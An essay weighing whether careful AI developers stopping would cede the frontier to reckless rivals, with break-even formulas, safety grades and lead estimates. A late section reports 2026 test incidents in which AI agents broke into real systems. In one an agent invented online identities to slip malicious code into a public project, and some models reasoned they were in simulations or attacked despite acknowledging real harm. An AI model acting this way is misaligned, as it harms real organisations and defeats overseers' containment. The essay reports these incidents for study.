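# Whether demanding unattainable safety standards cedes frontier AI to less careful developers

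## What the argument claims and where it came from

Frontier developers are the few companies and state projects that build AI systems at or near the highest current level of capability. Many researchers, including some who work for these developers, think that a sufficiently capable system could cause a catastrophe, either because people misuse it or because it pursues goals its makers never intended. Some of these researchers conclude that nobody should build such a system until its developer can show that it is safe, which no developer can do now.

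An old objection to demanding unattainable safety standards is that only careful developers will obey. According to this objection, called the ceding argument here, if careful developers refuse to build until they meet the standard, less careful ones will lead and the outcome will be worse. The more careful of two developers is the one whose system is less likely to cause a catastrophe. A pause is a halt of limited length, and a stop is a halt with no planned end. A developer's lead is the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability.

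Developers use the argument to explain why they keep building frontier AI, and outsiders use it to oppose proposals for a pause. People usually state it in a single sentence, which makes it easy to miss how many separate factual claims it contains.

### Security mindset

The strict standard comes from computer security. Security mindset, a phrase that the security expert Bruce Schneier used, is the habit of assuming that a system will fail wherever nobody has shown it to be safe, as if an adversary were looking for the flaw. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied the idea to AI in a fictional dialogue, MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017). His security professional, Coral, discusses a file of passwords. An ordinary cautious programmer hides the file, then encrypts it, then hides the key somewhere else. But a bug that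 lets an attacker read the disk probably exposes all of these together, so seven hidden keys are hardly better than two. Coral would store only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled form that the computer can check but cannot turn back into the password. The system then stays secure even if somebody reads the file, so the case for its safety depends on one fewer assumption that could be wrong.

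Passing many tests is not a substitute. Coral imagines a program that takes one kilobyte of input, which allows roughly 10^2,400 different inputs, and supposes that 10^100 of them make it misbehave. Testers trying a billion random inputs a second would not hit a bad one before the end of the universe, but an intelligent attacker might find one. Yudkowsky worries that a capable AI system can fail this way without an outside attacker, because its own search for ways to reach a goal can pick out the rare bad cases.

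He therefore wants a developer to give a short list of factual claims about the training process which imply that the system contains no plan to kill anyone. Nobody can write that list for a current system. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that no one knew how to train very powerful systems to be robustly helpful, honest and harmless. In *Claude's Constitution*, its account of the values it trains Claude towards, the company still concedes that a given model could turn out to have harmful values. There is so far little to argue about over whether anyone meets the standard.

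### Three meanings of "unattainable"

The ceding argument changes a good deal depending on why nobody meets the standard.

Suppose no developer could ever meet the standard, and that the standard is right, so that a system which fails it will probably end in catastrophe. Then the careful developer's system is about as deadly as anyone else's, it hardly matters who builds one first, and the ceding argument gives no reason to go ahead. (If the standard is impossible only because it demands zero risk, it should be replaced with a better one, regardless of what rivals do.) Anthropic accepts this consequence, holding that in its "pessimistic" scenario, where AI safety is essentially unsolvable, people must not develop very advanced systems at all. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would stop if it came to believe that building AI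 safely was impossible.

A standard can also be out of reach in the time available, as when meeting it might take ten years and rivals will arrive in two. The ceding argument fits this case best, but the careful developer that continues will miss the standard too. The argument therefore has to show that this is a lot safer than a careless developer missing it. For a "near-pessimistic" scenario, Anthropic, which builds at the frontier, contemplated halting AI progress while everyone's effort went into safety research. It added that signs of either bad scenario might be sudden and hard to spot, and that developers should act as though they may be in one until they have sufficient evidence that they are not. This position is quite close to security mindset.

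A developer might be able to meet a standard today, but only by accepting a slower and narrower product, and then lose its customers to a competitor that made no such sacrifice. Coral's example is OpenBSD, an operating system whose programmers put security first. It can't do a tenth of what the more popular Ubuntu does, because they could not review that much code. The ceding argument applies here because only one side makes the sacrifice, so a rule that held every developer to the standard would dispose of it. If nobody yet knows how to meet the standard, the same rule would halt the whole industry, which is much more to ask of a government.

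When a developer calls a standard impossible, it helps to ask which of these it means, because companies have an interest in describing expensive standards as impossible.

### The premises

Spelled out, the ceding argument needs five premises, and different evidence bears on each.

1. Someone will build the system anyway. This is false if the followers depend on the leader's discoveries to make progress, or if governments would forbid the work. Measuring how far behind the followers are, and how they catch up, tests the former; the reach of law tests the latter.
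2. The careful developer's stop would change who leads. A developer in third place can stop without altering who is first. A developer with a long lead can pause for part of it and still be ahead. The test is again one of measurement: how much ground a stop of a given length gives up.
3. The new leader would be more dangerous. Sloppier habits or worse manners are not enough. The chance of catastrophe has to be higher, and by a margin that matters, which calls for a direct comparison between the risk of stopping and the risk of going on.
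4. The stop would not itself make rivals safer. Rivals might slow down once nobody is chasing them, or they might speed up to take the vacant place. Testing this means predicting their response, including their response to a leader that shows publicly that it cannot meet the standard.
5. No agreement or law will bind everyone in time. Treaties, statutes and the means of checking compliance decide this one, and "in time" matters as much as "everyone".

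The argument's force also depends on what a developer promises. The ceding argument is aimed at a promise to stop regardless of what rivals do. A promise to stop only if rivals also stop cedes much less ground to them, and choosing between such promises is a separate problem.

If each of the five premises has an 80% chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. They aren't really independent, because rivals reckless enough to make the third premise true are probably also hard to influence and hard to bind by treaty. That raises the figure, but the conclusion can still be doubtful even when each premise is fairly plausible.

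### Where the argument came from

The claim that careful development takes longer predates the safety policies of today's AI companies. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (February 2017), Yudkowsky argued that an aligned system, one that reliably does what its makers intend, takes longer to build because it needs extra code and testing. He compared a responsible project that hurries where it can, while keeping its chance of success above 25%, with a project that cuts every corner. If both had the same ideas and similar computing power, he expected the responsible project to need at least 50% more time or two more years, whichever is less.

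He repeated the figure that November in a second dialogue, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, where Coral calls it a very optimistic lower bound. If the careless project takes three years, the careful one takes four and a half, and if the careless one takes six, the careful one takes eight. The careful project therefore needs a head start of eighteen months to two years to finish at the same time. The numbers rest on analogies, such as space probes and nearly bug-free NASA software, rather than on data from AI projects, so the 50% deserves little weight. It is harder to dispute that careful work takes longer, because, as Coral argues, anyone who finds a fast way of working carefully could work even faster by leaving out the care.

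The same dialogue contains an argument much like the ceding argument, but Coral doesn't endorse it. Her friend Amber has invested in a company that makes trading drones for countries with poor markets, and its head, Mr. Topaz, has given no real thought to security. Amber fears that he will reach the market first with insecure drones and damage it for years, so she proposes funding a safer competitor with more money. Coral replies that this is pointless unless the competitor has someone with real security mindset in charge. Otherwise it will be another careless project, and will make things harder for anyone trying to be first with a secure product. It might also frighten Topaz into rushing.

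Topaz worries that somebody else might build the drones first and misuse them, so the careless developer is making the ceding argument too. The argument may still be true, but hearing it from a developer is no evidence that the developer is the careful one.

Coral also argues that the value of a little extra care depends on how likely a project already is to succeed. She puts the odds against Topaz producing a secure system at 1,000,000 to 1. Good advice might improve his odds fivefold, to 200,000 to 1 against, but his chance of success would still round to zero. The same fivefold improvement would raise a 15% chance to about 47%. Much of the disagreement over the ceding argument is about how likely real developers are to succeed in the first place. If their chances are all as poor as Topaz's, the careful developer is barely safer than the careless one and the third premise fails. If the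 careful developer's chances are closer to even, its care could make a large difference, and Anthropic's strategy makes sense only in this case.

Anthropic was founded partly on a different argument, about research. In 2023 it maintained that many serious safety problems might appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. Too much caution would therefore leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. This is a reason to have access to frontier models even if nobody is racing. The ceding argument itself appears in Anthropic's constitution. The argument's first premise is that powerful AI is coming regardless, and if that is true, Anthropic says, it is "better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to cede that ground". The company calls this a calculated bet.

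By November 2026 Amodei was calling a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe AI is possible. Only the first is the ceding argument. He describes Anthropic's "race to the top" as getting rivals to copy good safety practices, and denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, a drawback of continuing development that the usual one-sentence version of the argument leaves out.

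By 2022 the argument was already common outside the companies. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, summarised a version by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which pressure to slow down mostly discourages the friendliest and most careful companies and "the reckless ones will get there first". The argument reached a much larger audience in March 2023, after the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked all AI labs to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It asked that the pause be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and that governments impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Kahn (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories, including the heads of the AI companies Stability AI and Conjecture.

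Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, opposed the pause "because it will simply benefit China" (Prakash, 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause*). The signatories had asked every lab to pause, so his objection depends on the prediction that Chinese developers would refuse, which is the fifth premise. Schmidt did not reject coordination altogether, and the South China Morning Post quoted him as wanting to get everyone together to discuss guardrails. *Why the FLI Open Letter Won't Work*, an essay in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, predicted that the letter would fail because of American companies. In its writer's view, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft accepted that the risks were real but would keep going until something went wrong.

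### The case for everyone stopping

People who hold the strict standard conclude instead that if no developer can show that its system is safe, no developer should build one. Yudkowsky's reaction to the 2023 letter was that "we need to shut it all down", which includes the careful developers as well as their rivals. When Amber asks Coral to be reasonable about her security requirements, Coral tells her that she is really negotiating with Murphy's Law. A standard that describes what a system needs in order not to fail doesn't get lower when a competitor ignores it.

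Grace adds that restraint is more common than the ceding argument assumes. Recombinant DNA researchers organised a moratorium on their own work. Countries have barely pursued human cloning, with little explicit coordination. American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed some 500,000 people a year worldwide. The Future of Life Institute listed similar cases, including changes to the human germline, in the notes to its letter. These cases show that people can hold back valuable technologies. But the fear of ceding comes from developers' expectation that whoever has the technology first will gain a lasting advantage, and the cases are weaker evidence about a technology of that kind.

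Grace's better argument is about incentives. Developers have no deep economic incentive to build a machine that would ruin them. Someone might still build it by mistake, as she allows, or because the gains come early and the damage comes late. Less careful developers are the most likely to make that mistake, so the case for everyone stopping depends on changing their minds or constraining them. The ceding argument concerns what a careful developer should do if neither happens. Someone can consistently believe that everyone should stop and that one developer stopping alone would make things worse. Whether stopping alone would make things worse depends heavily on whether the first stop makes the next one more likely.

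## Comparing the risk of stopping with the risk of going on

A developer that stops alone makes things worse only if stopping makes a catastrophe more likely than continuing would have. That comparison has to include the dangers of both the developer's own system and everyone else's, but critics of a careful developer tend to discuss only the first, and its defenders only the second.

### The break-even point

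Take two developers, one more careful than the other, and suppose for now that whoever first builds a sufficiently capable system decides how things turn out. If the careful developer goes on, it has some chance q of being first. The chance of a catastrophe is r_c if the careful developer is first, and r_l if the less careful one is. Going on therefore carries a total risk of

q·r_c + (1 − q)·r_l

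If the careful developer stops, the less careful one will be first. Its risk may change, though, because it may respond to the stop by slowing down or speeding up, and the stop might alarm a government into making rules. Let s stand for the net fall in r_l that the stop brings about (a negative s means that the stop makes rivals more dangerous). Stopping carries a risk of

r_l − s

Comparing the two, stopping is worse only if

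q(r_l − r_c) > s

The left side is the loss from stopping, which is the chance that the careful developer would have been first multiplied by how much safer that would have been. The right side is the gain from changing how rivals behave.

Suppose, for illustration, that q is 0.4, r_l is 0.30 and r_c is 0.10. Going on then carries a risk of 0.04 + 0.18, or 22%. Stopping carries a risk of 30% if it has no effect on rivals, so the careful developer is right to worry about ceding the frontier. But if stopping cuts the rivals' risk by more than 8 percentage points, to below 22%, it is the better choice.

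Now keep q at 0.4 and suppose that everyone's risk is much higher, with r_l at 0.95 and r_c at 0.90. Going on carries a 93% risk, and stopping is better if it cuts the rivals' risk by more than 2 percentage points. The careful developer could still truthfully claim to be safer than its rival, but the difference is too small to matter much.

The comparison depends heavily on s. If a stop would have no effect on rivals, the ceding argument succeeds even when the careful developer is only slightly safer than they are. But someone who expects a modest response from rivals has to show a large difference in care.

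The chance q of being first matters just as much. With the first set of risks, a developer in third place with a 5% chance of being first gives up 1 point by stopping, while a front-runner with a 90% chance gives up 18. So the argument against a permanent stop is strongest for a developer that is far ahead, which is also the one best able to pause.

### A pause instead of a stop

A pause keeps the careful developer in the race but lowers its chance of being first. In return, the developer gets time to make its own system safer, which a permanent stop doesn't offer.

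Suppose that in the first example a pause lowers q from 0.4 to 0.3 and lets the careful developer halve its own risk, from 0.10 to 0.05. The total risk is now 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.30, or 22.5%, slightly worse than the 22% from going on. Halving the careful developer's risk helps only in the 30% of cases where that developer is still first. If the less careful developer's risk also falls a little, from 0.30 to 0.29, the total is 21.8%, and pausing is safer than going on.

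Writing q′ for the careful developer's chance of being first after the pause, a pause reduces the total risk if

q′ × (fall in r_c) + (1 − q′) × (fall in r_l) > (q − q′) × (r_l − r_c)

In the example, the right side is 2 points. The careful developer's own improvement contributes 1.5, so the rest must come from rivals, whose risk would need to fall by about 0.7 points. A shorter pause could offset its added risk without any change in the rivals if it still halved r_c and lowered q only to 0.33.

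Safety work that the paused developer publishes and rivals adopt matters more than work it keeps to itself, because the pause makes rivals more likely to be first. A pause during which the developer learns nothing lowers q without any benefit, so anyone proposing a pause should be able to say what work it makes time for.

### What the formula leaves out

The most serious omission is that more than one dangerous system will be built. If the careful developer is first, the less careful one will probably still build its own system some months later. Suppose, with the first set of numbers, that this second system still carries its full 30% risk. The combined risk is then 37% (10%, plus 30% of the remaining 90%), which is higher than the 30% from the less careful developer alone. Being first helps only if it reduces the danger from later systems. With these numbers, it has to remove about a quarter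 of the second system's risk to bring the combined risk down to 30%. If it removes half, the amount by which a stop must cut rivals' risk falls from 8 points to 2.6. This calculation ignores any risk from the careful developer's own system when it comes second, which would count further against going on.

Amodei expects AI systems "pointed in the right direction" to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. The ceding argument depends on this claim, though people who make the argument in a sentence rarely mention it. The claim is plausible for cyberattacks, where a defender with the better model can find and fix weaknesses before an attacker does. It is less obviously true for a system that has escaped its developer's control.

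The formula also adds together accidents and misuse, which a developer's precautions may affect quite differently. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests and ban the people who make them. Such precautions could greatly reduce the risk of misuse while doing almost nothing about the risk of the developer losing control of the system. Someone who worries mainly about misuse, and believes their own company is the most responsible, therefore has a reason to race. But if they worry mainly about loss of control, and think nobody knows how to prevent it, they should regard racing as about the worst thing the company could do.

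The formula counts only catastrophes, but Amodei's objections to a pause include the good that AI could do in medicine, science and poverty reduction. A reader can include these benefits by deciding how much extra risk of catastrophe would be worth accepting to have them sooner. If the answer is 1 point, a stop in the first example has to cut rivals' risk by 9 points instead of 8. But the first premise of the ceding argument is that someone will build the system anyway. If so, the benefits will still arrive, perhaps a little later, and the world loses few of them when one developer stops.

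Finally, taking part in a race makes it faster. Amodei accepts that this is true of the leading company. The formula can capture some of this effect in s, because rivals may work more carefully when they have less to copy and less to chase. But hurrying also raises the careful developer's own risk and leaves everyone less time to pass laws or negotiate treaties. The formula leaves out both of these effects. It treats r_c as fixed, although r_c depends partly on whether the careful developer races, and it has no term for the lost time.

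Most of these corrections make stopping look better than it does under the simple formula. The exceptions are the correction for benefits and, for readers who think careful companies prevent misuse well, the correction for misuse.

### How much safer the careful developer is

People disagree most sharply about the size of r_l − r_c. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares think it is close to zero. In *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they first concede to the ceding argument that less careful companies can win. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and Boeing's managers played down flaws in the flight control system of the 737 MAX, whose crashes killed 346 people. Both companies were giants in competitive industries and still are. Cutting corners gets a product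 to market sooner, so Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason to expect recklessness to make a company lose.

They disagree with the ceding argument that it matters how careful the leading developer is. In their view, no team using anything like modern methods could build a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people, without causing a catastrophe. They add that even if it were possible, today's companies would fail. "The more cautious companies today are still reckless," they write, and they accuse Anthropic of changing its voluntary commitments at the last minute when it can't meet them. They think it gets credit for restraint only because observers judge it against less careful competitors.

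Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the other. The first is about what anyone knows how to do, so if it is right, better management doesn't help. The second is about how well companies do what they already know how to do, which they could improve.

Amodei holds nearly the opposite view. He thinks the probability of disaster depends on developers' choices rather than being fixed, and that the right choices can make the risks very small. Whether somebody can misuse a system depends on its safeguards and how the developer tested them. Whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well the developer can look inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong.

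Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, calls this the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment" in his reply to Amodei's essay. He grants that there is some truth in it, since developers can certainly make the risks worse by messing up, and safeguards do solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes Anthropic can build far more capable systems safely, or why he would notice in time if it couldn't. The objection is fair, because Amodei argues mostly that choices affect risk, which is a much weaker claim than that good choices bring it close to zero.

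The gap r_l − r_c has an upper limit, which makes the disagreement easier to handle. If the careful developer's risk is 90%, its rival's can be at most 10 points higher. If the rival's risk is only 5%, the careful developer's can be at most 5 points lower. Care makes the largest difference when the risks fall between these extremes. The table below applies the fivefold improvement in the odds of success from Yudkowsky's dialogue about Mr. Topaz to different starting points and gives the break-even with q at 0.4. All the numbers are invented.

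| Risk if the less careful developer is first | Risk if the careful developer is first | Difference in points | Points by which a stop must cut rivals' risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 95% | 79% | 16 | 6 |
| 85% | 53% | 32 | 13 |
| 50% | 17% | 33 | 13 |
| 30% | 8% | 22 | 9 |
| 5% | 1% | 4 | 2 |

The careful developer is equally careful in every row. Yudkowsky and Soares are near the top of the table, where it hardly matters who leads. Someone who thinks AI is nearly harmless is at the bottom and also has little reason to care who leads. The ceding argument is strongest for people who think a careless developer would more likely than not cause a catastrophe and a careful one might well avoid it.

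Yudkowsky and Soares report that Amodei puts the chance of a civilisation-level catastrophe at 10 to 25%. If that is the total risk of going on, and q is again 0.4, then a stop would have to cut rivals' risk by at most 7 to 17 percentage points. Those figures assume that the careful developer's own system carries no risk, so the real requirement is lower.

### Ratings of developers' safety practices

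Nobody can observe r_l or r_c directly. The closest thing to an independent comparison of developers is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose latest edition came out in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies from A+ to F on 37 indicators in six areas, using absolute standards instead of ranking the companies against each other.

| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
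|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D- | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | C- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | C- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The last column matters most for the ceding argument. It covers each company's strategy for extreme risks, its controls on models it uses internally, and its safety research. The two best companies got a D+, and panellists called the industry's efforts in this area "entirely inadequate". These results strongly illustrate Yudkowsky and Soares's point that companies are being graded on a curve. But the overall scores differ a lot. Anthropic's is eight times Mistral's, and the reviewers found no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety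 team.

The reviewers based their grades mostly on public documents, and the Future of Life Institute concedes that it can't easily tell a company with poor practices from one that publishes little about good ones. It has to assume that official reports are truthful. It couldn't assess how well companies protect their models from theft, because they seldom disclose this. Four of the nine companies (xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral) didn't return its survey, and three of those four are at the bottom of the table. According to *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, an AFP report published by NDTV, Mistral objected that the framework doesn't suit its approach to developing models. Mistral releases open models, which anyone can download and modify. The institute also organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause, so it has a view about whether the industry is safe enough,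 though outside experts set the grades.

A larger problem is that grades don't measure the probability of catastrophe. The gap between a C+ and an F could correspond to a difference of 30 percentage points or of half a point. If nobody knows how to control a very capable system, a company with excellent documents and strong whistleblower protections is about as dangerous as a company with neither.

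On misuse, what companies do with their models is better evidence than what they publish about themselves. In December 2025 DeepSeek released V3.2, which it described as only slightly behind the best American models. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* pointed out that the model's documentation didn't mention safety tests before release. DeepSeek may have run tests without disclosing them. But V3.2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download the numbers that make it work and easily remove any safeguards. Transformer thought V3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous. A more capable model released in the same way would be hard to take back. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reported in December that open-weight models also did worst in a comparison of how leading models behave when they act autonomously.

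Leading developers also differ from one another. In April 2026 Anthropic was withholding its model Mythos from the public because it was so good at cyberattacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as capable, and OpenAI released a version to everyone, relying on safeguards to block dangerous requests. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) noted that government testers had found a way round those safeguards in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the testers couldn't verify the final version. Two leading developers in roughly the same position had made different choices, as Amodei would predict. But the contrast soon faded. A leak of Mythos that same week cast doubt on Anthropic's own security, and by June Anthropic had released a successor with safeguards, Fable 5, to the public.

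### The test incidents of 2026

The evidence that careful developers also fail became much stronger in the summer, after the index's reviewers had finished collecting theirs. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later Anthropic began reviewing its own past tests.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on a check of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, which the company groups into three incidents, Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. In each test, a model had to break into a fictional network and find a hidden piece of information, and was told that it had no internet access. The models did have access,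 because Anthropic and the outside firm that provided the test environment had misunderstood each other. When the models came across real systems, they treated them as part of the exercise. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed anything.

The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that it was attacking a real company and carried on. Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. Its malicious software ran on 15 real computers. The newest, an internal research model, worked out that its target was real and stopped by itself, although later than Anthropic would have liked. Anthropic finds this somewhat encouraging but warns that three isolated incidents are not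 a controlled comparison.

Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. This isn't very reassuring for anyone comparing developers, because operational excellence is supposed to set a careful developer apart. Two organisations each assumed that the network was closed, whereas a person with a security mindset assumes a network is open until somebody has shown otherwise. Anthropic accepts that checking the connections beforehand, or watching the logs as the tests ran, would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. These are fairly ordinary precautions, and Anthropic, which has the highest overall grade in the index, had not taken them thoroughly enough.

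OpenAI's models had got out differently, by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. *AISN #78*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, predicted that making computer security strong enough to contain AI reliably would probably take years. If so, even the most careful developers will be running capable models with imperfect containment for some time.

Unsanctioned actions occurred even in tests run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that specialises in such work. AISI reported in August that it had run a cybersecurity exercise 122 times across several models, and that in 10 of those runs an AI agent acted without permission on the live internet against real people or organisations. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented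 several online identities to win over its maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI knows of no resulting real-world harm, according to its technical report, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog.

The test conditions were unusual. *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* (Shivam, 2026) explains that AISI had given the agents internet access so they could fetch their own tools, and had switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. The runs began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July.

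### Why incident counts are a poor measure of care

Incident counts alone can't show which developer is least careful, because they depend on several things besides care. In the British figures, Anthropic accounts for 17 of the 19 actions across the seven models, yet the expert panel had just rated it the most careful of their developers.

The results depend partly on how the tests are set up. Anthropic found trouble in about one run in 23,500 and AISI in about one in 12. AISI's rate was about 2,000 times higher, but that isn't a measure of carelessness, because AISI chose a demanding exercise, deliberately connected it to the internet and tested the most capable models. Capability also affects the results independently of the setup. A weak model can't persuade people to let it into a software project, however badly its developer trained it, so a developer's record can get worse because its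 models get better.

Counting incidents also makes companies that don't look for them seem safer. Anthropic learned of its three incidents only by searching, and it searched only after OpenAI's disclosure. A company that never reads its logs has nothing to report, and one that doesn't test its models for dangerous abilities has no test incidents. If DeepSeek really did skip its tests, its count of test incidents is zero for that reason.

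It is also hard to decide what to count. Anthropic's three incidents involved six runs, one of which affected 15 computers. AISI's 10 runs contain 19 actions. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, keeps a public monitor of AI incidents with summaries written by an AI system. Two of its entries, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) and *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), cover the same three breaches, so anyone who totals the entries counts those breaches twice.

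We learn more by asking who found the problem, how long it had gone on, and what the developer did next. Anthropic responded fairly well. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, began notifying the affected organisations four days later, and published its account within a week of starting the review. It did badly on duration, because the problem had lasted about three months. According to the Center for AI Safety, OpenAI's models were loose for several days before the company realised.

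A controlled experiment is better still, since it puts different developers' models in the same situation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt AISI's exercise as a simulation to study what had gone wrong. Mythos 5 often decided, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that attacking would harm real people. The failure was especially prominent in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

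This counts against Anthropic's explanation that its models misbehaved mainly because of a false belief, since a model that attacks after acknowledging that real people would get hurt has a different problem. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning suggests it believes it is in a simulation. The behaviour also counts against the ceding argument. If the same failure turns up across the industry, and most strongly in a model from the company with the best safety grade, it probably comes from training methods that all the developers share, and one company's extra care hasn't removed it.

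The study covers one scenario and doesn't measure any developer's chance of causing a catastrophe, so it can't establish that r_c is 90%. Neither can the summer's incidents, which did limited damage. Still, these results are closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares would expect than to what Amodei would. The evidence for a large difference between developers is mostly about misuse: who tests before release, who withholds a model, and who gives the weights away. For loss of control, there is little sign so far that the most careful developers are much safer than their nearest rivals.

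### Who would take over

The phrase "nearest rivals" matters because the formula includes only two developers. With several, r_l becomes an average over the developers that might be first instead, and if the most careful developer stops, the least careful doesn't necessarily take the lead.

Suppose there are three developers, again with invented numbers. A is the most careful, with a 40% chance of being first and a 10% risk. B is nearly as careful, with a 30% chance and a 13% risk. C is careless, with a 30% chance and a 40% risk. If all three go on, the total risk is about 20%. If A stops without affecting how B and C behave, the total rises by 1.2 points if B takes A's whole share of the chances, 12 points if C does, and 6.6 points if they divide it equally. To be worthwhile, a stop must reduce rivals' risk enough to offset this increase, which varies tenfold depending on who takes A's share.

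People who make the ceding argument usually have a less careful developer in mind. But if Anthropic stopped and OpenAI or Google DeepMind took its place, the leader's overall grade on the index would fall only from C+ to C, and its existential safety grade would stay at D+ or fall to D. The drop would be far larger if xAI or DeepSeek took the lead, and whether either could depends on how far behind the leaders it is.

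## Measuring how much ground a stop gives up

How easily a less careful developer could take the lead depends on how far behind it is and how long the careful developer pauses. The length of a pause is often public, but the gap between developers is harder to determine, partly because people who state it in months are measuring different things.

### Lag and lead

A follower's lag is the time since the leader first had the capability that the follower has now. A leader's lead is the time the follower still needs to reach the leader's current capability. Anyone can estimate the lag from release dates and test scores, but the lead has to be forecast. The two are equal only if the follower would make the same progress as fast as the leader did.

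A rival may well advance more slowly once the leader stops, because followers make some of their progress by copying. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) works from two estimates in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The first is that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and the second is that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped advancing. These can both be right if the rival, with nothing new to copy, would advance at between a third and two-thirds of the leader's earlier speed.

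The lead is therefore roughly the lag divided by the follower's speed relative to the leader's. If the lag is six months and the follower moves at half the leader's speed, the lead is 12 months, so treating the six months as the time available for a pause underestimates that time by a factor of two.

### How far behind the followers are

According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote in November that leading American developers are seldom more than a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months. These are upper limits, not averages. He was explaining why a six-week delay at Anthropic was a large sacrifice, so he had a reason to prefer short estimates.

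The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* starts from this figure but argues that it is probably too low, because Epoch dates a model from its public release. American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The article adds two months to account for this, making the lag about nine months.

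The Institute for Progress, a think tank, started from computing power instead. The top American developers have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, which, on past trends, should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that Chinese developers recover half of this lead through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. That leaves 6.5 months, close to Epoch's figure, but the agreement means less than it seems to because there is little evidence on how much distillation helps. ChinaTalk suspects that copying is worth a bit more than 6.5 months, because followers also buy older training data cheaply and pick up research ideas that others have already tested.

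How much ground a stop gives up depends heavily on who stops. If the whole American frontier slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy, and the AI Futures Project's longer catch-up time would apply. But if Anthropic stopped alone, Chinese developers could keep learning from OpenAI and Google, and would reach the level where Anthropic stopped after something closer to the ordinary lag. People who defend a national slowdown by arguing that China depends on American progress can't use the same argument to defend one company stopping alone.

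The lead also varies by skill. According to ChinaTalk, China is closest to the United States in agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software on its own. Customers can see the model's code and actions even when the company hides its reasoning, so competitors have plenty to copy. Coding ability also drives cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, so the lead may be shorter than average in the areas where being overtaken would be most worrying.

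Test scores can make the field look closer still. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, combines many tests into one Intelligence Index. In mid-June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 60 points, and OpenAI's best model, GPT-5.5, had 55. Fable 5 was unavailable in June, and the best model people could use was Claude Opus 4.8, with 56 points. A month later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was within one point of Fable 5, and Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, was within three. If the two months' scores are comparable, Kimi K3 in July roughly matched the best model the public could use in June.

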